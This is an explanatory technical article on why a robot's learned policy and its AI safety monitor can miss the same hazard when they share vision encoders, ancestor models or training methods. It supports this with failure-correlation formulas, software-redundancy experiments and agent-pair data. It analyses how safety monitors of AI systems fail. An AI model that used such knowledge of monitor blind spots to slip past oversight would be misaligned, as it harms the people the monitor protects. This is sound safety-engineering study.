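# Common-mode perception failures when a robot and its safety monitor share vision foundation models

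## What do a robot's policy and its safety monitor share?

Many robots that handle objects now run on a *policy*, a learned model that turns camera images and an instruction into motion. Policies make mistakes, so engineers may add a *semantic monitor*, a second model that judges from what is in the scene whether the robot's behaviour is safe or failing, and that can raise an alarm or stop the arm. The monitor protects people only to the extent that it catches the policy's mistakes. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one cause defeats two safeguards together. Vision is an obvious candidate for such a cause because both models usually contain a *visual encoder*, which turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers) for the rest of the model, and developers tend to choose the encoder from a short list of public pretrained models.

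We will use one invented example throughout. A robot arm in a home kitchen is holding a hot pan and has been instructed to put it on the counter. A person's hand is resting on the counter in the shadow of a cupboard. The policy's encoder produces nearly the same vectors for the shaded hand as for shaded counter, so the policy starts to lower the pan. The control software sends the current camera frame to the monitor with the question "Is the space under the pan clear?" The monitor's encoder also fails to distinguish the hand from the counter, so the monitor answers yes. In a *coincident miss* like this one, the policy misperceives a hazard and the monitor fails to flag the resulting action.

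How likely the second error was, given the first, depends on what the two models share. Some pairs share only the camera, while in others the monitor's only representation of the scene is the one the policy has already computed. These overlaps occur at different points on the path from image to motion.

### From an image to an action or a verdict

OpenVLA is a convenient example because its code and weights are public and the paper *OpenVLA* (2024) describes how it was built. It is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA). Its developers started with a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, and trained it further to output robot actions.

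The encoder cuts each 224-by-224-pixel camera frame into a grid of square patches. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) gives 256 patches for this model, so each patch is 14 pixels a side. A hand that fills 42 by 28 pixels of the frame would therefore cover about six patches. The encoder is a transformer, a network in which each patch's vector takes in information from all the other patches at every layer. The output for a patch therefore reflects both its own pixels and its surroundings, which in the kitchen case are dark counter.

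OpenVLA runs every frame through two encoders. Each patch yields two vectors, which the model joins end to end. A small network called a projector maps the joined vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The patch is then a token in the same sequence as the instruction's tokens. The language model, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, processes the sequence and generates seven action tokens, one for each dimension of the gripper's next movement. Each action token stands for one of 256 bins, which evenly divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in the training data. The cycle runs about six times a second on one high-end consumer graphics card.

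The model does not produce a list of objects at any point along this path that an engineer could check. If the hand is missing from the vectors, the model outputs the action tokens for an empty counter.

Other policies differ mainly in how they produce actions. $\pi_{0.5}$, the household-robot policy in *$\pi_{0.5}$* (2025), first generates a short subtask in text, such as "pick up the plate". A smaller set of weights called an action expert then turns random numbers into a chunk of continuous motion over ten refinement steps. Four cameras feed the text stage, and the two wrist cameras and the forward camera feed the motion stage. The developers sent these motions to simple tracking controllers with no trajectory planning or collision detection, so nothing downstream of the policy in that set-up would have detected a hand in the robot's path.

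A monitor built on a VLM processes images through the same steps up to the language model, which then generates words, but the details can differ considerably. Qwen3-VL, a family of public VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen team, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one token, so an image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 784 tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). The same hand would cover about eighteen of them. Qwen3-VL also passes features from three levels of its encoder into the first three layers of its language model, as the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes, so the language model receives more than the encoder's final output. A monitor may therefore receive finer visual detail than the policy it watches, even when their encoders are closely related.

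### How developers train the encoders

CLIP and SigLIP, the encoders that *SigLIP 2* (2025) gives as popular choices for VLMs, are *contrastive*. Their developers train an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures, so that an image's vector ends up close to the vector of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP's training has each image pick its caption out of a batch. SigLIP's training treats every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question. For an image vector $x$ and a text vector $y$, the loss is

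$$-\log \sigma\big(z\,(t\,x\cdot y + b)\big),$$

where $z$ is $+1$ for a true pair and $-1$ for a mismatched one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $t$ and $b$ are numbers that the training also adjusts. The pressure falls on whatever tells one caption from another. A caption such as "pan on a kitchen counter" gives the encoder little reason to keep a shaded hand apart from the worktop.

DINOv2 is *self-supervised* and trains without captions. It learns to give consistent outputs for different crops and partly masked copies of the same picture, which favours detail about shape and position. For this reason, OpenVLA's developers combined DINOv2, for spatial information, with SigLIP, for meaning. The resulting policy's *task success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task, was roughly ten percentage points higher than that of a policy built on another VLM, LLaVA.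 The developers credit the fused encoders, but the comparison swapped the entire VLM, so it cannot isolate DINOv2's contribution, and task success does not measure safety.

The developers of a new model can *freeze* an existing encoder, which leaves its weights as published, or *fine-tune* it, which continues its training on new data. This choice determines how much two models built from the same encoder still have in common. Freezing does little harm to a VLM's quality. *SigLIP 2* kept the encoder frozen while training a language model on top, and cited earlier work in which this had essentially no effect on quality. Robot policies seem to need fine-tuning. OpenVLA's developers found it crucial to fine-tune the encoder, and suspected that the pretrained version lacked the fine spatial detail that precise control requires. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a less resource-intensive option. It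 leaves each original weight matrix $W$ untouched and trains a small correction, so that the model computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices holding far fewer numbers than $W$.

### Five degrees of sharing

A policy and a monitor can share the same camera image, the same activations, the same encoder weights, an *ancestor model* (the public pretrained model that developers fine-tuned into each of them), or only similar training data and methods. This list runs only roughly from most to least shared, because unrelated models can use the same camera and models with identical weights can use different ones.

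A policy and a monitor that use the same camera image can fail together even if their models are different. If a pan hides a hand from the lens, or shadow makes the hand's pixels indistinguishable from sensor noise, no encoder can recover it. An August 2026 preprint describes a low-cost arm, the Niryo NED3 Pro, with one fixed colour-and-depth camera that is used to locate the object to be carried, locate any intruder in the workspace, and supply the frames in which a small VLM looks for human hands. The localisation relies mostly on geometry, using a calibrated mapping from the colour image to the tabletop and a comparison with a background frame, so it shares little with the VLM beyond the pixels. The VLM may easily detect a hand that the background comparison misses, but a smear on the lens would impair both.

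Monitors that share the policy's *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it runs, have no encoder of their own. *SAFE* (2025) introduces a failure detector that feeds the vectors from the policy's final layer, just before they become an action, to a network of one or two layers that outputs a failure score. The paper runs it on OpenVLA and on $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, two relatives of $\pi_{0.5}$. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, attach a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, to individual middle layers of OpenVLA. In both cases only the small classifier and its training labels are independent of the policy. If the policy's vectors contain no information about the shaded hand, the detector cannot detect the hand, though it could still respond to other signs that the policy is in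 difficulty.

SAFE's labels are also limited because they count a trial as failed based on whether the robot accomplishes its task. A trial in which the robot sets the pan down on someone's fingers may therefore count as a success.

When a policy and its monitor share *encoder weights*, their encoders are numerically identical and produce the same vectors from the same frame. The models can still differ in everything after the encoder and in the question the monitor receives. Two separately released models would share encoder weights if both teams had taken the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and frozen it. A single model can also serve as both policy and monitor. $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained both to answer questions about images and to produce motion, so a builder short of computing power could put the monitor's question to the policy itself. The encoder's output for the hand would be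 the same both times. The later layers would do somewhat different work, because $\pi_{0.5}$ lets image patches and prompt text influence each other and a question about hands changes the prompt. That leaves some room for a better answer, provided that the encoder preserved information about the hand.

A *common ancestor* is harder to spot, because it may lie several releases back. For example, NVIDIA says the backbone of GR00T N1.7, its policy for humanoid robots, is Cosmos-Reason2-2B, a VLM with the Qwen3-VL architecture. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* also notes that the backbone's configuration file declares a Qwen3-VL model. Architecture alone would not prove descent, since developers can copy a design and train it from scratch, but the model card for NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct as the base model.

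Qwen3-VL's encoder was in turn initialised from official checkpoints of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*. Qwen3-VL uses the version with about 400 million parameters by default, but the 2B and 4B models use the "Large" version with 300 million. NVIDIA's card for one GR00T checkpoint, *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1*, also states that camera frames pass through a pretrained SigLIP 2 transformer.

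The monitor in *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) initializes its encoder from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. GR00T N1.7 and RoboMonitor therefore derive from the same 300-million-parameter encoder.

The two vision encoders have different weights. The Qwen team first briefly trained only the layers connecting each encoder to its language model, then trained every part of each model, including the encoder, on about 2.1 trillion tokens. The 2B and 4B encoders were attached to different language models during this training. NVIDIA then trained one model on some 32,000 hours of real and 8,000 hours of simulated data. Ajith and colleagues adapted the other with LoRA, first on 25 hours of robot recordings and then on a small labelled set. Either model could have become more or less sensitive to a shaded hand during training.

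In the first stage of training, RoboMonitor learns to predict what a fixed copy of the original Qwen3-VL encoder will output for future frames, which pulls it back towards that encoder. If the encoder's output leaves out a hand, the training target does too.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, argue that most of an ancestor VLM's representation should usually survive training on robot data, because that data is far smaller and narrower than the data behind the VLM. They also report policies whose training had rewritten what they inherited. Opportunities for overlap are widespread. According to *VLM4VLA* (2026), developers of open-source VLAs commonly use the PaliGemma and Qwen series, among other VLMs. PaliGemma contains a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder (*PaliGemma*, 2024), the So400m variant (*Adapting Vision-Language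 Models for Evaluating World Models*, 2025). *VTCBench* traces the encoder of Kimi-VL, a VLM from Moonshot AI, to the same variant. A monitor built on Kimi-VL would thus share an encoder ancestor with $\pi_{0.5}$, whose backbone is PaliGemma, even if neither developer had planned it.

Models that share no checkpoint may still have learned from *similar data by similar methods*, which could leave them with similar gaps in perception. This is hard to check. The OpenVLA paper notes that the makers of SigLIP and DINOv2 have not released details of their training data, so an outsider cannot count the images that both encoders learned from.

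A routine update can give a policy and its monitor a common encoder ancestor. An operator of GR00T N1.7 would do this by upgrading the monitor from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) records that Qwen2.5-VL had an encoder trained from scratch and that Qwen3-VL replaced it with SigLIP 2. Keeping Qwen2.5-VL would still leave a connection, because the Qwen team used a version of it to rewrite the captions on which Qwen3-VL trained. Those captions could omit objects that the older model overlooked.

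### What the published systems contain

The table shows the documented lineage of three policies and three monitors. Guardian, the only one not yet described, is a VLM trained to check a robot's plan and to judge from before-and-after images whether each step succeeded (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, *Guardian*).

| System | Role | Encoder, and the model it came through | Later training of the encoder | Undisclosed or unmeasured | Source |
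|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Policy | SigLIP and DINOv2, through Prismatic-7B | Fine-tuned on robot data | Training images of both encoders | *OpenVLA* |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Policy | SigLIP So400m, through PaliGemma-3B | Further training on robot and web data | SigLIP's training images; how far the encoder moved | Pang and colleagues; *PaliGemma* |
| GR00T N1.7 | Policy | SigLIP 2 Large, through Qwen3-VL-2B and Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Fully trained by the Qwen team, before NVIDIA's own training | How far NVIDIA's training moved the encoder | NVIDIA; *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
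| SAFE | Monitor | None; takes the policy's final-layer activations | None | Whatever is undisclosed for the policy | *SAFE* |
| Guardian | Monitor | InternViT-300M, through InternVL3-8B | Frozen | Overlap with the training images of any policy | Pacaud and colleagues |
| RoboMonitor | Monitor | SigLIP 2 Large, through Qwen3-VL-4B | Fully trained by the Qwen team, then LoRA | How far the adaptation moved the encoder | Ajith and colleagues |

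The version numbers matter. GR00T N1.6 used a different backbone, called Eagle, so the entry for N1.7 does not carry over to it.

SAFE is the only monitor in the table that its developers ran on any of these policies or their close relatives. The other combinations are hypothetical. GR00T N1.7 and RoboMonitor would have a documented common ancestor. OpenVLA with RoboMonitor would pair an original SigLIP encoder with a descendant of SigLIP 2, which is similar in method, and the policy's DINOv2 encoder would have no counterpart in the monitor. OpenVLA and Guardian have no documented encoder in common. Guardian would be the better choice for either policy based on lineage alone, but lineage only shows where a common error could arise. Finding out how often one does requires measurements on each pair of policy and monitor.

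Pacaud and colleagues added Guardian as a checker to 3D-LOTUS++, a manipulation policy that uses a language model for planning, and average task success on ten unseen simulated tasks rose from 0.45 to 0.54. A gain of that size means that Guardian caught some of the policy's failures in time to correct them, but it does not show what share of the policy's misperceptions Guardian also missed.

### Misperceiving a scene and misjudging it

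In the kitchen case, both models *misperceive* because their encoders' output vectors don't represent the hand. A model can also *misjudge*, which means that its action or verdict is wrong even though the vectors do represent the hand. The monitor might be able to describe "a person's hand beside the pan" and still answer that the space is clear, because it interpreted "under the pan" as only the spot directly below. The policy might represent the hand and still lower the pan if no training demonstration showed a robot waiting for someone to move.

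The Niryo preprint gives an example of the difference. When its developers asked their small VLM to label frames as safe or unsafe, it defaulted to a single label. When they asked how many human hands were visible, it separated all ten frames with a hand from all ten without. They had used the same twenty frames to choose the question, so the perfect score doesn't estimate accuracy in use. It does show that the information had reached the language model, since only the question had changed. The counting rule also introduced its own misjudgement. If a forearm is visible but its hand is out of frame, the count is zero and the frame is labelled "safe", however well the encoder has captured the arm.

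The two faults need different repairs, since a different encoder or another camera may fix a misperception but not a bad question. The policy's and monitor's misjudgements can also coincide because their language layers are related. For example, GR00T N1.7 and a Qwen3-VL monitor both have language layers that began in the Qwen3 series, and replacing the monitor's encoder would not change that.

Published accounts of missed failures rarely separate encoder errors from reasoning errors. Pacaud and colleagues show a real-robot case in which Guardian judged a failed grasp to be successful. The encoder may have lost the gap between gripper and object, or the reasoning may have overlooked it. Guardian writes out its reasoning step by step, but the language model generates that text, so it is not a direct record of what the encoder passed on. In RoboMonitor's trials on a real packing task, the monitor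 detected 15 of 18 failures, and either kind of error could explain each of the three misses.

A probe, a small classifier trained on the encoder's vectors, can help distinguish a fault in the encoder from one further on. If the probe can find the hand in those vectors while the monitor outputs "clear", the information was available and the fault lies after the encoder. Failure to find the hand is weaker evidence of a fault in the encoder, because the probe may have lacked good training examples. Mahato and Ren also caution that extracting information from a network's activations with a classifier does not show that the network uses it.

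## How much protection is lost when their errors coincide?

Suppose engineers test the kitchen robot's policy and its monitor separately on a large set of scenes that each contain a hazard. The policy misperceives the hazard in 1% of the scenes, and the monitor misses it in 5%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.05%, or one coincident miss in 2,000 scenes. This calculation is valid only if the monitor's miss rate is the same in the scenes where the policy fails as in the rest. If its miss rate is higher there, coincident misses are more frequent than that, and a correlation that looks small can make them almost ten times as frequent.

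### The joint-failure formula

Write $p$ for the probability that the policy misperceives a hazard and $q$ for the probability that the monitor misses it. Let $A$ equal 1 in a scene where the policy errs and 0 otherwise, and define $B$ in the same way for the monitor. The product $AB$ equals 1 only when both err, so its average over all scenes is the rate of coincident misses. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so $P(\text{both}) = pq + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$. The correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no quantities, $\phi$ (phi), is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Rearranging gives

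$$P(\text{both}) = pq + \phi\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.05$, the square root is about 0.0217. A $\phi$ of 0.2 therefore adds 0.43 percentage points to the 0.05% expected under independence, for a total of about 0.48%.

The *conditional miss rate*, $P(\text{both})/p$, is the share of the policy's hazardous misperceptions that the monitor also misses. In this example, it rises by about 2.2 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in $\phi$.

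| $\phi$ | Coincident misses per 100,000 hazardous scenes | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 158 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 267 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 484 | 48% |
| 0.44 (the maximum) | 1,000 | 100% |

The monitor catches 95% of hazards in every row, but at $\phi = 0.2$ it misses about 48% of the policy's errors. The policy also correctly perceived more than 99% of the hazards the monitor catches, so the 95% figure is very weak evidence of how the monitor performs when the robot needs it.

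The maximum of 0.44 follows from the two error rates. The models can't fail together more often than the policy fails, so $P(\text{both})$ is at most 1%. At that limit the covariance is $0.01 - 0.0005 = 0.0095$, and dividing by 0.0217 gives 0.44. The correlation $\phi$ can reach 1 only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. A value of 0.2 is nearly halfway to the worst possible case for this pair, although it would count as a weak correlation in most other settings. If developers reduced the policy's error rate to 0.1% without changing the monitor, the maximum would fall to about 0.14. They therefore can't simply apply a value of $\phi$ from one pair of models to another pair with different error rates. Testing the policy and the monitor separately doesn't reveal $\phi$ either, because it depends on whether they fail on the same scenes.

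### Scenes that are hard for both models

Two models can have correlated errors even if they share nothing. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why for computer programs. They considered a population of programs that different people had written independently to one specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of those programs that fail on input $x$. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

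$$P(\text{both}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the independence estimate, and the variance is the excess over it. The excess is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability $0.5(0.4^2) + 0.5(0.6^2) = 0.26$, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence implies, although neither coin affects the other.

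Variation in difficulty is usually much greater than that in perception. Suppose that 98% of the hazardous scenes in a kitchen are well lit and 2% are dark, and that the policy and the monitor each err in 0.5% of the well-lit scenes and 50% of the dark ones. Suppose also that they have no weights, training data or ancestor model in common, so that within each kind of scene their errors are independent. Each model's overall error rate is then 1.49%, and squaring it gives an independence estimate of 0.022%. The actual rate of coincident misses is

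$$0.98(0.005^2) + 0.02(0.5^2) \approx 0.50\%,$$

which is about 23 times as high. The monitor catches 98.5% of all hazards but misses 34% of the policy's errors, and $\phi$ is about 0.33. Almost all the coincident misses happen in the dark.

Shared weights could make this worse. If both models used the same encoder and failed on exactly the same dark scenes, with their well-lit errors still independent, the conditional miss rate would rise to about 67%. Giving the monitor an unrelated encoder might then bring the rate back to 34%, but no lower while the same scenes remain hard for both models. Replacing the shared encoder would therefore prevent only some of the coincident misses.

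When an image is difficult, a single model's answers to different questions also tend to be wrong together. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) describes a robot that asks a VLM separate questions about one image, such as whether a shelf is clear and whether the fridge is open. The method first multiplies the probabilities of the answers to estimate how likely each complete description of the scene is. This step assumes the answers are independent. Azran and Keren say that assumption is probably false in practice, but they adopt it because modelling the real dependencies is often intractable. Asking a monitor three questions about one dark frame therefore provides much less protection than three independent monitors would.

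Adding more models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a majority vote decides the output, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and 10% of programs fail on the hardest inputs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model, which lets difficulty vary between inputs, it takes seventeen. They invented the spread of difficulty for this calculation because no measurements existed.

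Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that developers deliberately write by different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the excess over independence is the covariance between the two functions:

$$P(\text{both}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

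Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that what is hard for one method may be easy for another, and that a pair with negative covariance would fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the kitchen example, if both models kept the same error rates but the monitor's hard scenes were a different 2% from the policy's, coincident misses would fall from 0.50% to about 0.012%, roughly half the independence estimate. This could happen if the monitor used a heat-sensing camera, which might find a hand in shadow easily but have trouble with a hand right beside a hot pan.

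### The beta factor

Safety engineers often reduce common causes to a single number. IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems, uses the *beta factor*, $\beta$, for this purpose. It is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause which disables the other channel too. The remaining failures coincide only by chance, so for two identical channels that each fail with probability $p$,

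$$P(\text{both}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $\beta = 10\%$, this gives 0.108%, about eleven times the independence estimate. For identical channels that rarely fail, $\beta$ and $\phi$ are nearly equal.

The standard's method for estimating $\beta$ addresses common causes of hardware failure. An assessor scores design features such as physical separation and diversity, then converts the score into a value of $\beta$. The procedure does not measure whether two visual encoders miss the same objects, so the resulting $\beta$ would be a poor guide to coincident misses.

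The model's assumptions also fit a policy and its monitor badly. It assumes that the channels are identical. In the example with $\phi = 0.2$, however, coincident misses make up 48% of the policy's errors but only about 10% of the monitor's, so neither figure can serve as $\beta$ for both. The model also assumes that $\beta$ is constant. In the example with dark scenes, a $\beta$ of about 0.33 reproduces the overall rate, but it averages over two very different situations. If winter evenings raised the share of dark scenes from 2% to 10%, coincident misses would become five times as common and the fitted $\beta$ would rise to about 0.44, with no change to either the policy or the monitor. Eckhardt and Lee objected similarly to an earlier reliability model with a single correlation factor, because the probability of a common failure is likely to vary with the input.

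### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and gave each finished program its own set of 200 acceptance tests so that a shared set would not filter out common faults.

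They then ran all the programs on a million randomly generated inputs and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. Each run produced 241 results, and a discrepancy in any of them counted as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 127 such inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

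The published tables of failures also show how much pairs can differ. Version 20, from California, was correct on 99.91% of the inputs. Yet it failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed, so it would have caught none of those failures if it had been version 8's monitor. Version 20 also failed together with version 3, another Virginia program, on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. That overlap corresponds to a $\phi$ of about 0.22, close to the value in the kitchen example. Most of the 162 pairs with one program from each university never failed on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes the average over such pairs, so an engineer can't use it to determine how much a particular robot's failures overlap with its monitor's.

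Some of the common faults came from misunderstandings that several programmers shared. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed.

Proponents of multi-version programming, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, objected that Knight and Leveson's programs were small, their development process undisciplined and their testing inadequate. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that the later UCLA experiment, which its developers said contradicted theirs, counted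 faults but did not test whether failures were independent. By their account, a NASA-led group analysed twenty more programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and reached the same conclusion. Their reply is partisan, but the critics it quotes offer no statistical test in which independence held.

Redundancy still reduced failures substantially in the experiment. According to the reply, the average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, while groups of three programs with a majority vote failed on about 0.4 in 10,000. Nobody could have predicted the size of this improvement from the individual failure rates.

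Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, reached a similarly mixed verdict about industrial systems. They knew of no reported catastrophe attributable to software design faults in safety-critical systems with diverse software, but thought the evidence insufficient to say how much the diversity had contributed. They note that the same uncertainty applies to a separate subsystem that monitors the main software and keeps its commands within safe limits, which is close to the role of a robot's monitor. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible amount of testing could justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates the most demanding applications require.

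### Pairs of language-model agents

Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the idea again now that language models can produce programs cheaply. Running a second copy of a model to check the first is cheaper still, and *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two such agents fail together.

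The agents were language models doing text-based retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored every result, so no judging model could add its own correlations. In the main experiment, one agent passed its work to a second, and both used the same model, Mistral Small 24B. Across 6,000 tasks, the first agent failed 39.4% of the time and the second 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent failed on 92% of the tasks that the first had failed.

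Replacing the second agent with a model from another vendor, Google's Gemma 3 12B, weakened the association between the agents' failures, but most of it remained. Both agents failed on 33.1% of tasks, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Using Ministral 8B instead, a different model from the original vendor, was not consistently better or worse than using Gemma, so changing the vendor as well as the model did not reliably reduce the dependence further. The experiment included only one replacement of each kind, and Ministral was weaker than the model it replaced, so this is thin evidence for a general rule about vendors.

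These agents were not robots and processed no images. In the main experiment, the second agent also worked from the first one's output, so an error could pass from the first to the second. In two other arrangements, the agents received the task separately and never saw each other's output, but their failures were still strongly associated. The association was weakest between two agents from different vendors, where the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed. Passing errors along may explain some of the association in the main experiment, but it cannot explain the association between agents that worked separately.

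A policy and monitor that both receive the camera frame directly are like the agents that worked separately. If the monitor instead receives a scene description generated by the policy, it can inherit the policy's error, as the second agent could.

The failure rates in these experiments are also far higher than those of a useful safety monitor. A smaller set of 1,901 tasks is closer to the kitchen example. The first agent, based on xAI's Grok 4.5, failed 1.7% of the time, and the second, a Mistral agent, failed 5.9% of the time. The second agent failed on all 33 tasks that the first agent failed. These agents also worked in sequence, and Bhardwaj and colleagues caution against comparing the strength of the association with that in the main experiment. The result still illustrates how a checker with a low overall failure rate can miss every failure of the system it checks.

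Whether dependence between failures helps or hurts depends on how a system uses its components. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that when a task requires both agents to succeed, positive dependence makes success more likely than independence predicts, because the failures fall on fewer tasks. A robot's monitor is meant to succeed when the policy fails, so the same dependence increases the risk.

### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

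Eckhardt and Lee counted errors as coincident when two programs failed on the same input, whether their incorrect outputs were the same or different. Critics of Knight and Leveson argued that only matching wrong outputs should count as a system failure, since different ones don't form a wrong majority in the vote. Knight and Leveson disagreed, because a system that has to keep working still fails if it produces no usable result.

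The argument depends on whether there is a safe way to stop, as there was in two systems that Knight and Leveson describe. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold for long enough. Backup procedures then allowed the aircraft to continue and land safely. A Swedish railway system near Gothenburg turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. In both cases, two different errors would be much less dangerous than two identical ones, because the difference would trigger a safe response.

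A robot arm can often stop safely too, but the control software typically can't compare the policy's output with the monitor's. Suppose the policy's encoder represents the shaded hand as bare counter, while the monitor misidentifies it as a folded cloth that can safely stay under the pan. The errors differ, but the monitor's yes-or-no output doesn't show this. The policy outputs a downward movement and the monitor outputs that the space is clear, so there is no visible disagreement and no alarm. This counts as a coincident miss in the joint-failure formula, just as it would if both models had missed the hand for the same reason.

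If the monitor detects the hand and the policy does not, the monitor raises an alarm and the arm stops. If the policy detects the hand and waits but the monitor misses it, there is no alarm. That does no harm by itself, but the monitor would not have helped if the policy had missed the hand too. The monitor can also falsely detect a hand, which stops the robot unnecessarily.

The control software could catch more of the cases where the two models make different errors if it had richer outputs to compare. For example, it could query each model about what is under the pan or where the free space begins, and stop the arm if the answers conflicted. OpenVLA would need an additional component to answer. $\pi_{0.5}$ could answer without one, but its answer might not reflect what guided the motion. The comparison would still miss the error if both models wrongly output that the counter is empty.

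## When does a visual encoder's mistake reach both models?

When the kitchen robot lowers its pan onto the hand, the encoder may have discarded the evidence of the hand. The vectors may instead represent the hand, but the policy's later layers ignore it. Or the policy may read the scene correctly and still produce the wrong motion. The arm moves the same way in all three cases, so a count of coincident misses based on the robot's behaviour combines them.

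Only discarded evidence passes directly to the monitor through a shared encoder. Write $f$ for a frozen encoder that both models use, $x_h$ for the frame with the hand and $x_e$ for the same frame without it. If $f(x_h) = f(x_e)$, then

$$g(f(x_h)) = g(f(x_e))$$

for any later layers $g$, whatever their size or training. The monitor has to give the same answer for both frames, so it is wrong about one of them.

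The equation doesn't determine which answer the monitor gives. A monitor that answered "not clear" for both frames would stop the robot above the hand, but also above every empty counter in shadow. Developers who tune a monitor to avoid such false alarms push it towards answering "clear" for both. In practice the two sets of vectors will rarely be exactly equal, so whether the encoder has discarded the difference between the frames is partly a matter of degree. Later layers can amplify a small difference if their training rewards doing so.

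The monitor is more likely to catch the error if the encoder's output still contains information about the hand. If the policy's later layers ignore that information, the monitor's later layers may still use it, because they have different weights and are used to answer a direct question. If the policy interprets the scene correctly but moves badly, the monitor only has to report the hand, not plan a motion around it.

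### CLIP-blind pairs

In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pictures that CLIP encodes almost identically although people can easily tell them apart. To find them, they compared CLIP's encodings with those of DINOv2, the encoder trained without captions. From two large image collections, they kept pairs whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means the vectors point the same way) but whose DINOv2 vectors had a similarity below 0.6. They inspected these *CLIP-blind pairs* and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of them, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. A model scored a point only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair, so guessing would earn 25%.

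People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Of the six VLMs tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% guessing rate. A blind spot in the encoder would produce a score below 25%, because a model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets one right but receives no credit. But a language model that tends to answer "left" would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone aren't enough to establish that the encoder is the cause.

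Two other results are further evidence that the encoder contributes to these errors. Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as orientation and counting, and found that LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the patterns where CLIP did badly, with correlations above 0.7. Nine patterns are few points for a correlation. The second result is more persuasive. When they retrained LLaVA with a mixture of CLIP and DINOv2 vectors, its performance on the pairs improved as DINOv2's share rose to 75%, although it became worse at following instructions. The comparison favored DINOv2, because the selection rule had excluded any pair that DINOv2 confused.

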